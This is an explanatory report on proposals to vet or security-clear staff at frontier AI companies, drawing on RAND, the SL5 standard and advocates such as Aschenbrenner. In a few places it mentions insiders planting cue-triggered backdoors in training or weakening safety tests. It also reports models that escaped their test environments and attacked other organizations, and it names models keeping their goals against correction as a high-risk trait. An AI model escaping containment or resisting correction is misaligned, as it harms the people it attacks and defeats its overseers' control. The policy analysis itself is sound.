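# Proposals to Require Government Security Clearances for Frontier AI Staff

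## What is a security clearance, and what checks do frontier AI staff face now?

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information. Governments use clearances to protect military plans, intelligence sources and weapons designs. Since about 2023, security researchers, policy writers and some US officials have argued that people with access to the most capable AI models should go through the same or similar vetting. Some want to require clearances for certain AI jobs. Others would accept tougher background checks run by the companies themselves, or keeping foreign staff away from the most sensitive work.

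The proposals target insiders, people whose authorized access would let them steal, sabotage or leak what an organization protects. Most computer security is designed to keep outsiders out, but insiders already have access. Vetting is an attempt to judge people before giving them that access.

### What an insider at an AI company can reach

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training such a model produces its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, which are stored in very large files. Anyone who copies these files can run the model on other computers, where the company that built it cannot monitor its use, and can train it further to remove its safeguards. The company cannot recover the weights once they have been copied.

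Someone who can change the training process can do harm without stealing anything. They might alter the data or code so that the model behaves normally until it receives a particular cue, or quietly weaken a safety test. The company, and perhaps the government, would go on trusting the altered model, and the company would ship it to customers.

Research secrets are harder to protect than model weights because employees carry them in their heads. An employee can reveal them in a job interview as easily as by copying files to a drive. These secrets include training methods, the design of the next model, and the many things a company tried and found useless. A rival who learns them still needs chips and engineers to use them, so the damage comes more slowly than with stolen weights.

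An employee may have only one of these kinds of access. An infrastructure engineer may be able to copy weights without knowing how they were produced, while a researcher may know the full training method but lack permission to download the weights. A vetting rule therefore has to specify which staff it covers. Technical controls can slow the copying of a large file, and a second reviewer can catch a bad change to training code. Neither does much to stop researchers from passing on what they remember, so protecting that knowledge depends mostly on judging whether they can be trusted.

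### How a US clearance works

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues from the research institute RAND, describes a US procedure with up to six steps. People cannot apply for a clearance on their own behalf, so the first step is for a government agency, or a company already cleared for classified work, to sponsor them for a job that needs the access. Staff of AI companies would be sponsored as contractor employees. The rules for contractors are set out in *FAQs* for company security officers, published by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon body that conducts about 95 percent of federal background investigations. The company decides which positions require access under a classified contract, but only the government can grant, deny or revoke a clearance.

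The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire. For decades this has been the SF-86, which asks for a complete ten-year employment history and the names, addresses and birth dates of relatives. A false or incomplete answer can itself lead to a denial. The government is slowly replacing the form with a simpler Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. DCSA began using the new form in April 2026 but had collected only a little over 300 by the end of that quarter, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform.

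Next, in an initial screening, the agency checks the applicant's identity, citizenship and credit, and searches federal financial and law enforcement databases. Some agencies grant an interim clearance at this point. For an interim Secret clearance, DCSA wants a favorable review of the questionnaire, a clean fingerprint check, proof of citizenship and, where they exist, favorable local records. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that, across federal vetting as a whole, 80 percent of workers begin their jobs before anyone has made a final decision about them. The estimate is rough, because only about half of agencies sent in data, and it includes many jobs that involve no secrets.

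An investigator then conducts a background investigation, verifying the applicant's answers, collecting records and, at the higher levels, interviewing the applicant and people who know them. Top Secret investigations also include checks on a spouse or live-in partner. An official called an adjudicator then decides the case by weighing favorable and unfavorable facts against thirteen national guidelines, an approach DCSA calls the whole-person concept. Some agencies also require a polygraph or a medical or psychological examination. Walsh and colleagues note that one agency may accept a risk that another refuses.

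A favorable decision makes the person eligible at one of three levels, which the government defines by the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause:

- Confidential: damage to national security.
- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is divided into compartments, each with its own access list. A person with Top Secret eligibility needs separate approval to access a compartment. SCI is often mistaken for a fourth clearance level above Top Secret.

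Eligibility alone does not give someone access to any particular file. They must also have a need to know, meaning that their current duties require that specific information. For example, someone with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines has no right to read about satellites. An organization can vet people for eligibility without limiting access by job, or do the reverse.

The distinction also complicates the count of clearance holders. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, counts about 5.4 million people as of October 1, 2022. About 5 million of them were with the Defense Department or its contractors. The total includes people eligible for sensitive positions as well as those eligible for classified information, so it is not directly comparable with older figures from ClearanceJobs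 (2022), a news site for cleared workers, which put the number eligible for classified access in 2019 at 4.2 million, including 1.3 million with Top Secret clearances. Many eligible people have no current access. The Pentagon counts them separately, and the Performance Accountability Council reports that both groups have been growing and that some people who have left their jobs are still in the system. All of these counts are rough, and GAO found that 24 of the 28 population statistics it checked for 2024 were inaccurate or incomplete.

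People with clearances used to be reinvestigated every five to ten years. DCSA ended those reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. Continuous vetting has replaced them, using automated checks of records on terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit and public filings, along with any checks a particular agency adds. Clearance holders still update their questionnaire every five years, and they must report certain events in their own lives and worrying behavior by colleagues. According to GAO's *Federal Workforce*, the government's reform council says that all national security personnel are now enrolled in continuous vetting. The backlog of continuous vetting alerts that needed an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the third quarter of fiscal 2026.

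### What happens after a denial

Contractor employees have had a right to a hearing since 1960. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court rejected a clearance process that gave people no chance to cross-examine witnesses, because neither Congress nor the president had authorized it. President Eisenhower responded with an executive order authorizing a process with procedural protections. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) runs the resulting system and describes the steps in its *Overview*. The government sends the applicant a statement of reasons. The applicant may reply and request a hearing before an administrative judge, and may bring witnesses and a lawyer at their own expense. The judge issues a written decision. Whichever side loses has 15 days to appeal to a panel of three judges, who look for errors and accept no new evidence.

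The standard favors the government. Access must be "clearly consistent with the interests of national security," and the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that these decisions should "err, if they must, on the side of denials." A contested case can also take months. Jones's *DOHA Hearings* follows one software engineer at a defense contractor who received her statement of reasons on May 9, 2025, testified by video, and lost on January 30, 2026, 266 days later. A government shutdown accounted for 43 of those days. This is a single case, and DOHA publishes no average.

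Military personnel and civilian Pentagon employees have a separate track. DCSA used to hold hearings for those whose clearances it proposed to deny or revoke. The Department of War's *Legal Determination* (2026), issued by the Pentagon's general counsel in February, ended these hearings because an executive order entitles such people to appear before an authority "other than the investigating entity," and DCSA is the investigating entity. The memorandum also voided decisions based on those hearings and sent the cases to DOHA. ClearanceJobs (2026) reported that a Justice Department opinion in May extended the ban to intelligence components that investigate their own people. The ruling has little direct effect on contractors, who already went to DOHA. But it settles that the body that investigates a person should not also hear the appeal, a principle that matters for any scheme modeled on clearances.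 The head of a Pentagon component can still suspend someone's access at any time.

### What "require clearances" can mean

A security clearance governs access to classified information, and the weights of commercial AI models are generally not classified. Under the executive order on classification, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or had someone produce for it. A model that a company trains with its own money and sells to the public ordinarily falls outside that definition. The company's research staff may therefore work with some of the world's most valuable secrets without handling anything that requires a clearance.

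Before any employee can get a clearance, the company needs its own, known as a facility clearance. DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request External* requires a government contracting office or a cleared prime contractor to sponsor the company, and DCSA then confirms that the company has a legitimate need for classified access under a classified contract. A company cannot clear itself or buy clearances for work it might do later, as the recruiting-site guide *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?* explains. An AI company with a classified contract can use it to sponsor only the staff who work on that contract. DCSA also tells company security officers to reduce the number of clearance holders whenever possible, whereas a rule covering everyone with access to frontier weights would increase it.

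A call to "require clearances" may refer to any of four policies. The first is a formal clearance requirement, which would need new legal authority unless the staff do classified work. The second is clearance-style vetting, in which the company uses the questions and continuous checks of a clearance but makes the decision itself. The third is government assistance, in which the government might check names against its own records or warn a company that a foreign intelligence service is approaching its staff, but the company still makes the hiring decision. The fourth is a nationality bar, which excludes foreign staff from some work without investigating anyone.

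These policies can treat the same person quite differently. Suppose an engineer who maintains the servers that hold a company's weights is a Canadian citizen with a US green card and a spotless record. Under a formal clearance requirement, she would almost certainly lose her access, because only citizens can get clearances, with rare exceptions. Under company vetting, she would probably keep it. The company would both investigate her and make the decision. It could interview her and check commercial records, but it could not search the federal databases that give a clearance investigation much of its reach. With government assistance, someone could search those databases, but the company would still decide. Under a nationality bar, her record would not matter, and the result would depend on how the bar was worded. US export law does not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a bar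 using that definition would let her stay but remove a colleague on a work visa, while a citizens-only bar would remove them both.

Arguments for one of these policies often don't support the others. For example, if clearances are useful mainly because they draw on federal records, that supports involving the government, but not having companies copy the questionnaire. If the main worry is that a foreign state could threaten an employee's family abroad, citizenship is a poor measure of the risk, since naturalized and native-born citizens can have relatives abroad too.

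### What the companies do now

The leading companies already do some of this on their own. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a November 2026 Financial Times report based on a person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces." Aristedes Mahairas, its head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

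Of the companies described here, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes closest to clearance-style vetting. It has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff, and it told the Financial Times that it applies "strict" personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Strict vetting could mean anything from a commercial criminal-record check to lengthy interviews about money and foreign contacts. In a filing with the US securities regulator before its November 2026 stock listing, Anthropic told investors that it has been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects more of them. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Identity checks at hiring address fake applicants but not pressure on an honest employee two years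 later, which is the problem continuous vetting is meant to address.

Hiring intelligence veterans and installing turnstiles does not show how well a company protects its information day to day, and the fullest public evidence on that concerns OpenAI. Reuters interviewed five people familiar with the company for a November 2026 report, republished by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Staff had raised concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. The main complaint was how much everyone could see. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access to the code could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the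 research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size may once have offered some protection, but AI agents can now search that much material.

OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. It called itself one of the most targeted organizations in the world and said it invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states. One of the Reuters sources said that the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. In early November, a few weeks after prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device in a conference room, the company announced a security sprint with outside researchers, according to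 EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

Two employees also emailed top executives about weak security in testing months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations, according to a New York Times investigation published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to be released on time. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders in such tight competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security."

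Most of these employees' complaints concern need-to-know restrictions or ordinary security engineering, and few concern whom the company hired. Even if every OpenAI engineer had held a clearance, they could all still have read the same repository. A company could restrict that access today without government help, and OpenAI says it has begun to do so. Vetting matters for the people who still have access after that, because some staff must be able to train the models and move the weights.

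## What do RAND and later security studies recommend for staff?

Most later studies of how to protect AI models from theft build on RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends that AI companies check every employee's background, rescreen anyone near the weights and limit how many people can reach them. It does not call for government clearances, even at the highest of its five security levels. Later proposals have moved closer to clearances. The most detailed one, a standard from March 2026, at first relied on vetting by the companies, but its June revision describes government vetting as the stronger option.

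RAND had released an interim version in 2023. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reported that the researchers had by then identified about 40 ways to steal a company's model weights, and the final count was 38. For the final report, the team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, six were government national security personnel who specialized in information security, and only two were specialists in insider threats.

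The report covers only the theft or copying of weights, and only what companies can do themselves. A clearance requirement would be a government action, so its absence from the report does not show opposition to it.

### How an attacker could use people

Five of the 38 methods work through people. The table gives the experts' rough estimates of the chance that a single operation using each method would succeed.

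| Method | Crime syndicates and industrial spies | Standard operations by leading states | Top-priority operations by the strongest states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Extorting an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting a trained agent hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Gaining leverage over the company, for example by investing in it | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
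| Getting the company's leaders to approve access | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

These estimates are for an average technology company with only basic protections, facing the most capable attacker in each group. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so bribing an employee could count even if it yielded only a password. The numbers informally combine expert opinions, which varied widely for this group of methods, but the experts agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

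By these estimates, criminals would find it much easier to bribe or threaten an employee than to get their own candidate hired. Checks before hiring mainly guard against planted candidates, but they can also reveal debts or secrets that would make someone easy to bribe or blackmail later.

RAND also points out that recruiters can hide whom they work for and choose a story that fits the employee's beliefs. They might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that leaking a file would slow it down, or tell one who thinks the company is too secretive that the leak would serve transparency. People recruited this way would not report a foreign contact because they would not know they had one.

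### What RAND's five levels require of staff

RAND's scale runs from Security Level 1 (SL1), which should stop amateurs, to Security Level 5 (SL5), which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states. Each level adds to the measures in the levels below it. RAND offers these measures as benchmarks to inform a company's security team, not as a compliance standard.

At SL1 and SL2, staff get security training, and at SL2 the security team also tests them with fake phishing messages. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

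SL3 is the first level meant to stop an insider. The summary table lists only an "insider threat program," which Appendix B describes. The company checks the background of every employee. Anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems also goes through "extensive screening" every six months, though the appendix does not define "extensive" and refers readers to federal guides on insider threats. Employees learn how to report suspicious behavior by colleagues. RAND supports this measure by citing a Pentagon study of employees convicted of taking information, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases people had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

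SL3 also limits how many people can have each kind of access:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights, through an interface that restricts how much data comes out.
- 50 people may work with the weights directly, on a computer or network cut off from all others.
- 20 people may copy the weights, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

Technical controls such as the restricted interface can reduce the need for trust. In one of RAND's examples, each researcher has a quota of one gigabyte of output a month. The weights of some frontier models already took up a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, in 2024. A thief might not need the whole file, because compressed or partial copies can still work well, so RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller. On those figures, a dishonest researcher who used the entire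 quota for theft would need more than eight years to remove a usable copy of a one-terabyte model. Five researchers working together would need 20 months, by which time the model would probably be out of date. For people who can copy the whole file at once, the company depends on vetting and on requiring several approvals.

SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading states, and it has two tiers of vetting. For everyone with access to internal systems, the company runs a program comparable to the one the US government requires of organizations that handle classified information. For people with direct access to the weights, it runs one comparable to the Personnel Reliability Program, the Pentagon's scheme for people who work with nuclear weapons. This program includes some monitoring of employees and, "if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies," which is the closest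 the report comes to proposing government help with vetting.

RAND also includes occasional integrity testing in SL4 because at least some forms have deterred misconduct, though it is unclear how well such tests predict who will misbehave.

At SL4, the company must also vet its investors and tell employees how to contact someone outside the company, such as the FBI, if they suspect a senior official is involved in improper access. Company vetting handles such cases badly because executives are unlikely to order an investigation of themselves.

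### Does SL5 imply clearances?

SL5 calls for "protection equivalent to that required" for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information. Appendix B lists this requirement under the security of the weights and applies it to systems that contain the weights or can access them. It therefore doesn't mean that staff need Top Secret clearances, although the summary table alone could suggest that. The appendix refers to the federal specifications for building secure rooms, advises companies to consult the government for the rest, and adds that government accreditation "is not necessary."

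Under personnel security, SL5 adds only personal protection. Executives and people who handle sensitive material get guards and counterintelligence support to make them harder to threaten. Under physical security, SL5 also bars anyone from working with the system alone.

RAND does not conclude that "equivalent protection" includes equivalent vetting, though the phrase could be read that way because the government lets only cleared people use its own systems at that level. A company could not clear its own staff in any case.

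RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that meeting all of its requirements would probably take help from the national security community. Proponents of clearances could cite this, but the help described in the appendix for SL5 is mostly technical. For example, security agencies could recommend trustworthy hardware suppliers and advise on tamperproof enclosures for the devices that hold the weights.

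### How many people should have access to the weights?

The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorized to access model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts that number aggressively, for instance to the "low tens." Others thought such a deep cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND took a middle position, arguing that better interfaces would ease much of the conflict between security and productivity, since researchers could do most of their work without being able to copy the weights.

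The number of people who would need clearances depends on what kind of access the requirement covers. If it covered only people who can copy the weights, and companies kept to the SL3 limit, it would apply to about 20 people at each company. If it covered everyone who can run code on the weights, it could apply to 100 or more. Covering everyone who knows how the next model works would include far more people, because many researchers and engineers need that information for their work.

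The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. On the highest levels, some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. These may well include strict vetting, although RAND does not report the experts' views on it separately.

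### Protecting training and research ideas

Limits on copying do not stop an employee from corrupting a model during training. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the think tank IFP in 2025, proposes a national program to protect AI systems from "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage," a broader aim than that of the 2024 report. Personnel security is one of the program's five areas of work, alongside hardware, software, facilities and support across all of them. The broader aim means more people need vetting, because an engineer who prepares training data might be able to plant a flaw in a model without having access to the finished weights.

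Research ideas are even harder to protect with technical limits. RAND left them out of the 2024 report partly for this reason, noting that a model's design is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer." In 2026, it published a separate report on algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. To show their value, RAND reports that for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. A rival that stole such techniques could do more with the chips it already had.

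RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* mainly recommends compartmentalization. It says a company should limit the number of places where a complete idea is written down, give access only to people who need it for their work, and keep research areas separate. That would address the complaint of the OpenAI employees who could read the details of projects unrelated to their own.

The report has its own five-level scale, ISL1 to ISL5. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary business security. ISL3 adds insider-risk controls and a formal system for classifying and compartmentalizing information. ISL4 and ISL5, which aim to protect ideas against highly capable states, could require "intensive personnel vetting," isolated facilities, and compartmentalized supply chains. RAND presents these measures as major trade-offs for a company.

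"Intensive personnel vetting" could mean a government clearance or a thorough check by the company. Still, the case for vetting is stronger for what researchers know than for model weights, because output limits don't apply to memory. Compartments help by reducing how much each person knows, but they also make it harder for researchers to build on one another's work.

### Who should do the vetting?

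Nevo and his coauthors addressed companies. Another RAND team, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, asked what the government might do. They studied seven US security regimes, in industries that included nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. From this work they drew four possible approaches:

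- Congress could pass binding security standards for high-risk developers, enforced by a new institute in the Commerce Department.
- The government could authorize developers for federal use only if they met certain standards.
- The industry could certify its own members.
- Companies and the government could cooperate voluntarily in particular areas.

Their summary treats personnel vetting as a form of voluntary cooperation, in which the government could give developers more access to its vetting programs and to its teams that test computer systems by attacking them. This assistance would not require anyone to hold a clearance.

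Mitch and colleagues rate voluntary cooperation lowest of the four approaches for security, mainly because companies could decline to take part. They rate binding standards highest for both security and likely compliance, but also expect them to burden industry the most. These ratings cover each approach as a whole, so they provide little evidence about vetting in particular. A law could also combine the two approaches by requiring companies to vet certain staff and giving those companies access to federal records to do so. RAND funded the study partly with gifts from Open Philanthropy and states that its donors do not influence its findings.

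### The SL5 Standard and its five tiers

The most detailed rules for staff come from the SL5 Task Force, which set out to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into something a company could build. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project brought together more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders and data center operators. It has a working group on personnel security. The project aims to give US companies the option of reaching SL5 in the coming years, and of activating it within three to six months of deciding to do so.

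Some of the people behind this work know the technical problems well but also run organizations that could gain if AI companies followed its recommendations and spent more on security. Lisa Thiergart, who led the task force with Philip Reiner, founded and runs Security Level 5, a lab that is prototyping secure data centers in coordination with frontier AI companies, according to her profile at MATS, an AI safety research program. Dan Lahav, who coauthored the 2024 RAND report, is chief executive of the AI security company Irregular.

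The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first published in March 2026, adds requirements to a federal catalog of security controls. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Companies must assign every job to one of five Sensitivity Levels, based on its access to protected models and critical security systems. SenL-1 covers jobs with ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of the model weights. Companies must review these assignments every year and whenever a job changes significantly.

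Under the March text, employees in every tier fill in a "Private SF-86," a disclosure form modeled on the government's questionnaire. The company then checks their answers against whatever sources a private employer may lawfully use. Higher tiers have additional requirements, as the table shows.

| Tier | Checks and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private SF-86, periodic criminal checks and account audits | A standard nondisclosure agreement and notice of monitoring |
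| SenL-3 | More monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts and accepting limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and with references | Giving notice of travel and following two-person approval rules |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems | Special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving the company |

Even marketing staff would therefore fill out a form based on the one the government uses for people who handle secrets. The form's value depends on which records the company can check the answers against, and those do not include federal databases.

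The company rescreens SenL-1 staff every 18 months and higher tiers more often, with SenL-5 staff rescreened every 13 months. It also rescreens people who move to a higher tier or whose monitoring raises a concern. This is much more often than the government's old reinvestigations but less often than the six-monthly screening RAND suggested at SL3 for anyone with access to the weights. Neither document defines its screening in enough detail to show which would find more problems.

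The task force adds other controls to the tiers. Systems that can reach protected information must sit inside "Red Zones," areas built to the construction standards of government rooms for compartmented intelligence. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, must stay with a SenL-5 escort, and the company logs everything they do. Two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must approve sensitive operations on the weights. One reason for this rule in the standard is that private vetting is weak against sophisticated adversaries. Someone the company has wrongly trusted would still need to deceive or recruit a second person.

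These rules could be hard to apply to researchers. The company would also run its experiments on the protected network, so researchers using it would have to work inside a Red Zone. The company would have to either give many of them SenL-5 status, which the standard describes as a role for weight custodians, or have its few SenL-5 staff spend much of their time escorting the rest. AI agents that run experiments without a person at the keyboard would ease the problem.

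The standard calls SenL-5 status a "clearance," but the company grants it and no government recognizes it, so this report treats it as clearance-style vetting. In the March text, the task force describes private vetting as "inherently limited" and warns that companies may need government involvement to vet staff well enough against the strongest states. It mentions classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, and new legislation as ways to get that involvement.

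### The government route and the private route

In the June revision, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, the standard's section on vetting, now focuses on people who can enter "Weight Enclaves" without an escort. These are the most restricted parts of the network, where software has direct access to the weights. The company must vet these people in proportion to their access, and it can choose between two ways to do so.

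One option is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and adjudicates staff under its existing powers. The SL5 Task Force expects this to provide "the strongest assurance," but notes that it would require the government's participation and might require new legal authority. The government's own reinvestigation rules would apply, which now mostly means continuous vetting.

The other way is to use the SenL tiers, which a company can adopt on its own, though the task force says this route would "benefit greatly" from government information-sharing. The revised section no longer describes the Private SF-86 or the interviews, and leaves such details to a separate document on the tiers. The task force also calls vetting at the highest tiers "an active area of research," so it does not regard either route as finished.

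The standard's preference for government vetting rests on a judgment that government investigators have better access to records and stronger legal powers. It cites no test in which they caught people whom company investigators had missed. The judgment is plausible for someone with a hidden link to a foreign service, which might appear only in an intelligence file. The company's managers and logs may be a better source on someone who develops a grievance at work.

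The choice between private vetting and government clearances would also affect who can do the job. The March text lists two unsolved problems with private vetting: how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, and how far a company may monitor employees in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. A company that solved the first problem could keep foreign staff in SenL-5 posts, while requiring ordinary government clearances would exclude nearly all of them.

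## Why do some people want AGI research staffed like a classified program?

Some writers want the people building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive work, to work under rules like those for nuclear weapons designers. Their argument starts from the rivalry between the United States and China. They expect the first country to build AGI to gain a military advantage that others might never overcome. RAND and the SL5 Task Force start instead from possible attackers and work out which defenses would stop them.

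The argument has four premises:

- AGI would decide the balance of power between states.
- A rival can steal a model's weights and the methods used to build it.
- Rival states recruit and coerce insiders to get such things.
- Companies that compete on speed spend too little on security.

The advocates conclude that the state must vet the staff.

### How strong are the premises?

The best-known version of the argument is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, where he wrote an internal memo criticizing its security. OpenAI then fired him, allegedly for leaking, according to Harris and Harris (2025). Their report for the consultancy Gladstone AI, *America's Superintelligence Project*, makes much the same case as *Situational Awareness*.

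Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, will probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He most fears a theft just after a company builds a model that can do AI research by itself. A rival that copied the weights could immediately automate its own research, however far behind it had been. The case for extreme measures depends heavily on this forecast. If AI gave every country gradual gains instead, stolen weights could still cost a company billions, but ordinary trade secret protection might be enough.

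For the near term, Aschenbrenner worries more about stolen methods than stolen weights. He estimates that better algorithms make computing power go about three times as far each year. At that pace, two years of secret progress are equivalent to having about ten times as many chips, and four years to about a hundred times as many. He roughly estimates that US export controls triple Chinese companies' computing costs, so one year of leaked methods could offset that increase. A leak would help this much only if the rival would not have found the same methods on its own in the meantime.

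Some evidence of insider theft is public. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets and passing them to Chinese companies. The material ran to more than 2,000 pages and included details of Google's chips, according to *America's Endangered AI* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article. According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, Ding pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop and exported it as PDFs. Blocking that kind of copying might have stopped him without vetting staff.

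Claims about the frontier companies are harder to check. Harris and Harris think the Chinese state has "almost certainly" penetrated all of them, but they rely largely on unnamed former officials, and parts of their report are redacted. One official told them that a power outage near Berkeley had panicked Chinese students in a dorm because they were about to miss compulsory check-ins with their handlers. The story may be true, but it is weak evidence about AI companies, and it had passed from a dorm adviser to counterintelligence staff to the official before it reached Harris and Harris.

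Aschenbrenner treats underinvestment in security as a tragedy of the commons. A company that accepts a 10 percent slowdown for better security falls behind its competitors, even if the country would benefit from every company doing the same. RAND also cites competitive pressures as a problem for voluntary security commitments, and the OpenAI staff who complained that release dates came before security described the same pressure from inside the company. Aschenbrenner's claim that the companies did basically no background checking is out of date, at least for Anthropic, but the complaint about incentives is still being made. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in November that Washington should treat the companies' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.

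### What the advocates ask of staff

Aschenbrenner's list of requirements includes "extreme personnel vetting and security clearances," with regular integrity tests. All research staff would work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, in teams that could not see one another's work. They would have much less freedom to leave their jobs, and nobody could run code without a second person's approval.

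Aschenbrenner proposes these rules for a government-led AGI effort, not for ordinary private companies. In *The Project*, a later essay in the series, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the government will lead such an effort and a few hundred core researchers will move to a secure site. He thinks it could work through defense contracts, like the government's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without outright nationalization. Companies with classified contracts can already sponsor staff for clearances, so the effort might need little new clearance law. He describes his main claim as a prediction rather than a recommendation. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls did not match the security response he expected.

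*The Project* also has an argument for vetting that does not depend on foreign spies. An unvetted employee with access to a superintelligent model might misuse it without anyone noticing, and a chief executive could hold something like military power. Vetting might catch the employee, but Aschenbrenner wants a government chain of command to deal with the risk from the chief executive.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, noted that neither Congress nor the Trump administration otherwise planned to regulate the industry much. People who want clearances can cite the Commission's sentence for its comparison with the Manhattan Project, but the sentence does not mention staff or propose clearances.

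Harris and Harris go into the most detail on personnel. They interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year and concluded that everyone working on a national project would need a security clearance. Investigators would ask applicants where they have traveled and where their families live, then check the answers against other sources. Staff would have to accept monitoring of their communications and hand over personal phones and laptops for review. Harris and Harris admit that this would slow research and frustrate researchers.

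Yet they would rather have private firms run better checks than use the existing clearance process. Security professionals told them that Top Secret investigations take too long and ignore useful information, such as dark web data, phone location and advertising data, and foreign-language records. The government would certify the private checks, probably under an executive order. The order would also let AI companies hire and fire people based on these checks without facing wrongful termination lawsuits. According to a footnote, "cleared" data center workers need not hold an actual government clearance.

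Political scientist Jason Ross Arnold comes closer to a formal clearance requirement in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), an article for the national security site War on the Rocks. He would leave low-risk models unregulated and require safety evaluations and some secrecy for medium-risk ones. Staff working on high-risk models would need "federal vetting and clearance," continuous security training and a program on insider threats. A model could count as high-risk if, for example, it could plan strategically or keep its goals when people tried to change them. A task force of company executives, independent computer scientists and security officials would set the boundaries between risk levels.

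Arnold also wants a new classification system that would treat high-risk models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. That would address the main legal obstacle to clearances, which is that a company's own model is generally not classified. He thinks a full Manhattan Project may not be necessary, so the government could require clearances without launching one. He relies heavily on Harris and Harris for evidence of weak security, and they cite Aschenbrenner, so a warning that appears in all three does not amount to three independent findings.

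### Which premises lead to clearances?

Even if all four premises are true, the government may not need to clear the staff itself. High stakes justify expensive precautions, but they don't show which ones work. The risk to model weights is mostly a reason for technical controls. Stolen methods and foreign recruiters are better reasons for vetting, but companies could do that themselves. If they won't spend enough on it, Congress could require them to vet their staff and still leave the decisions to them.

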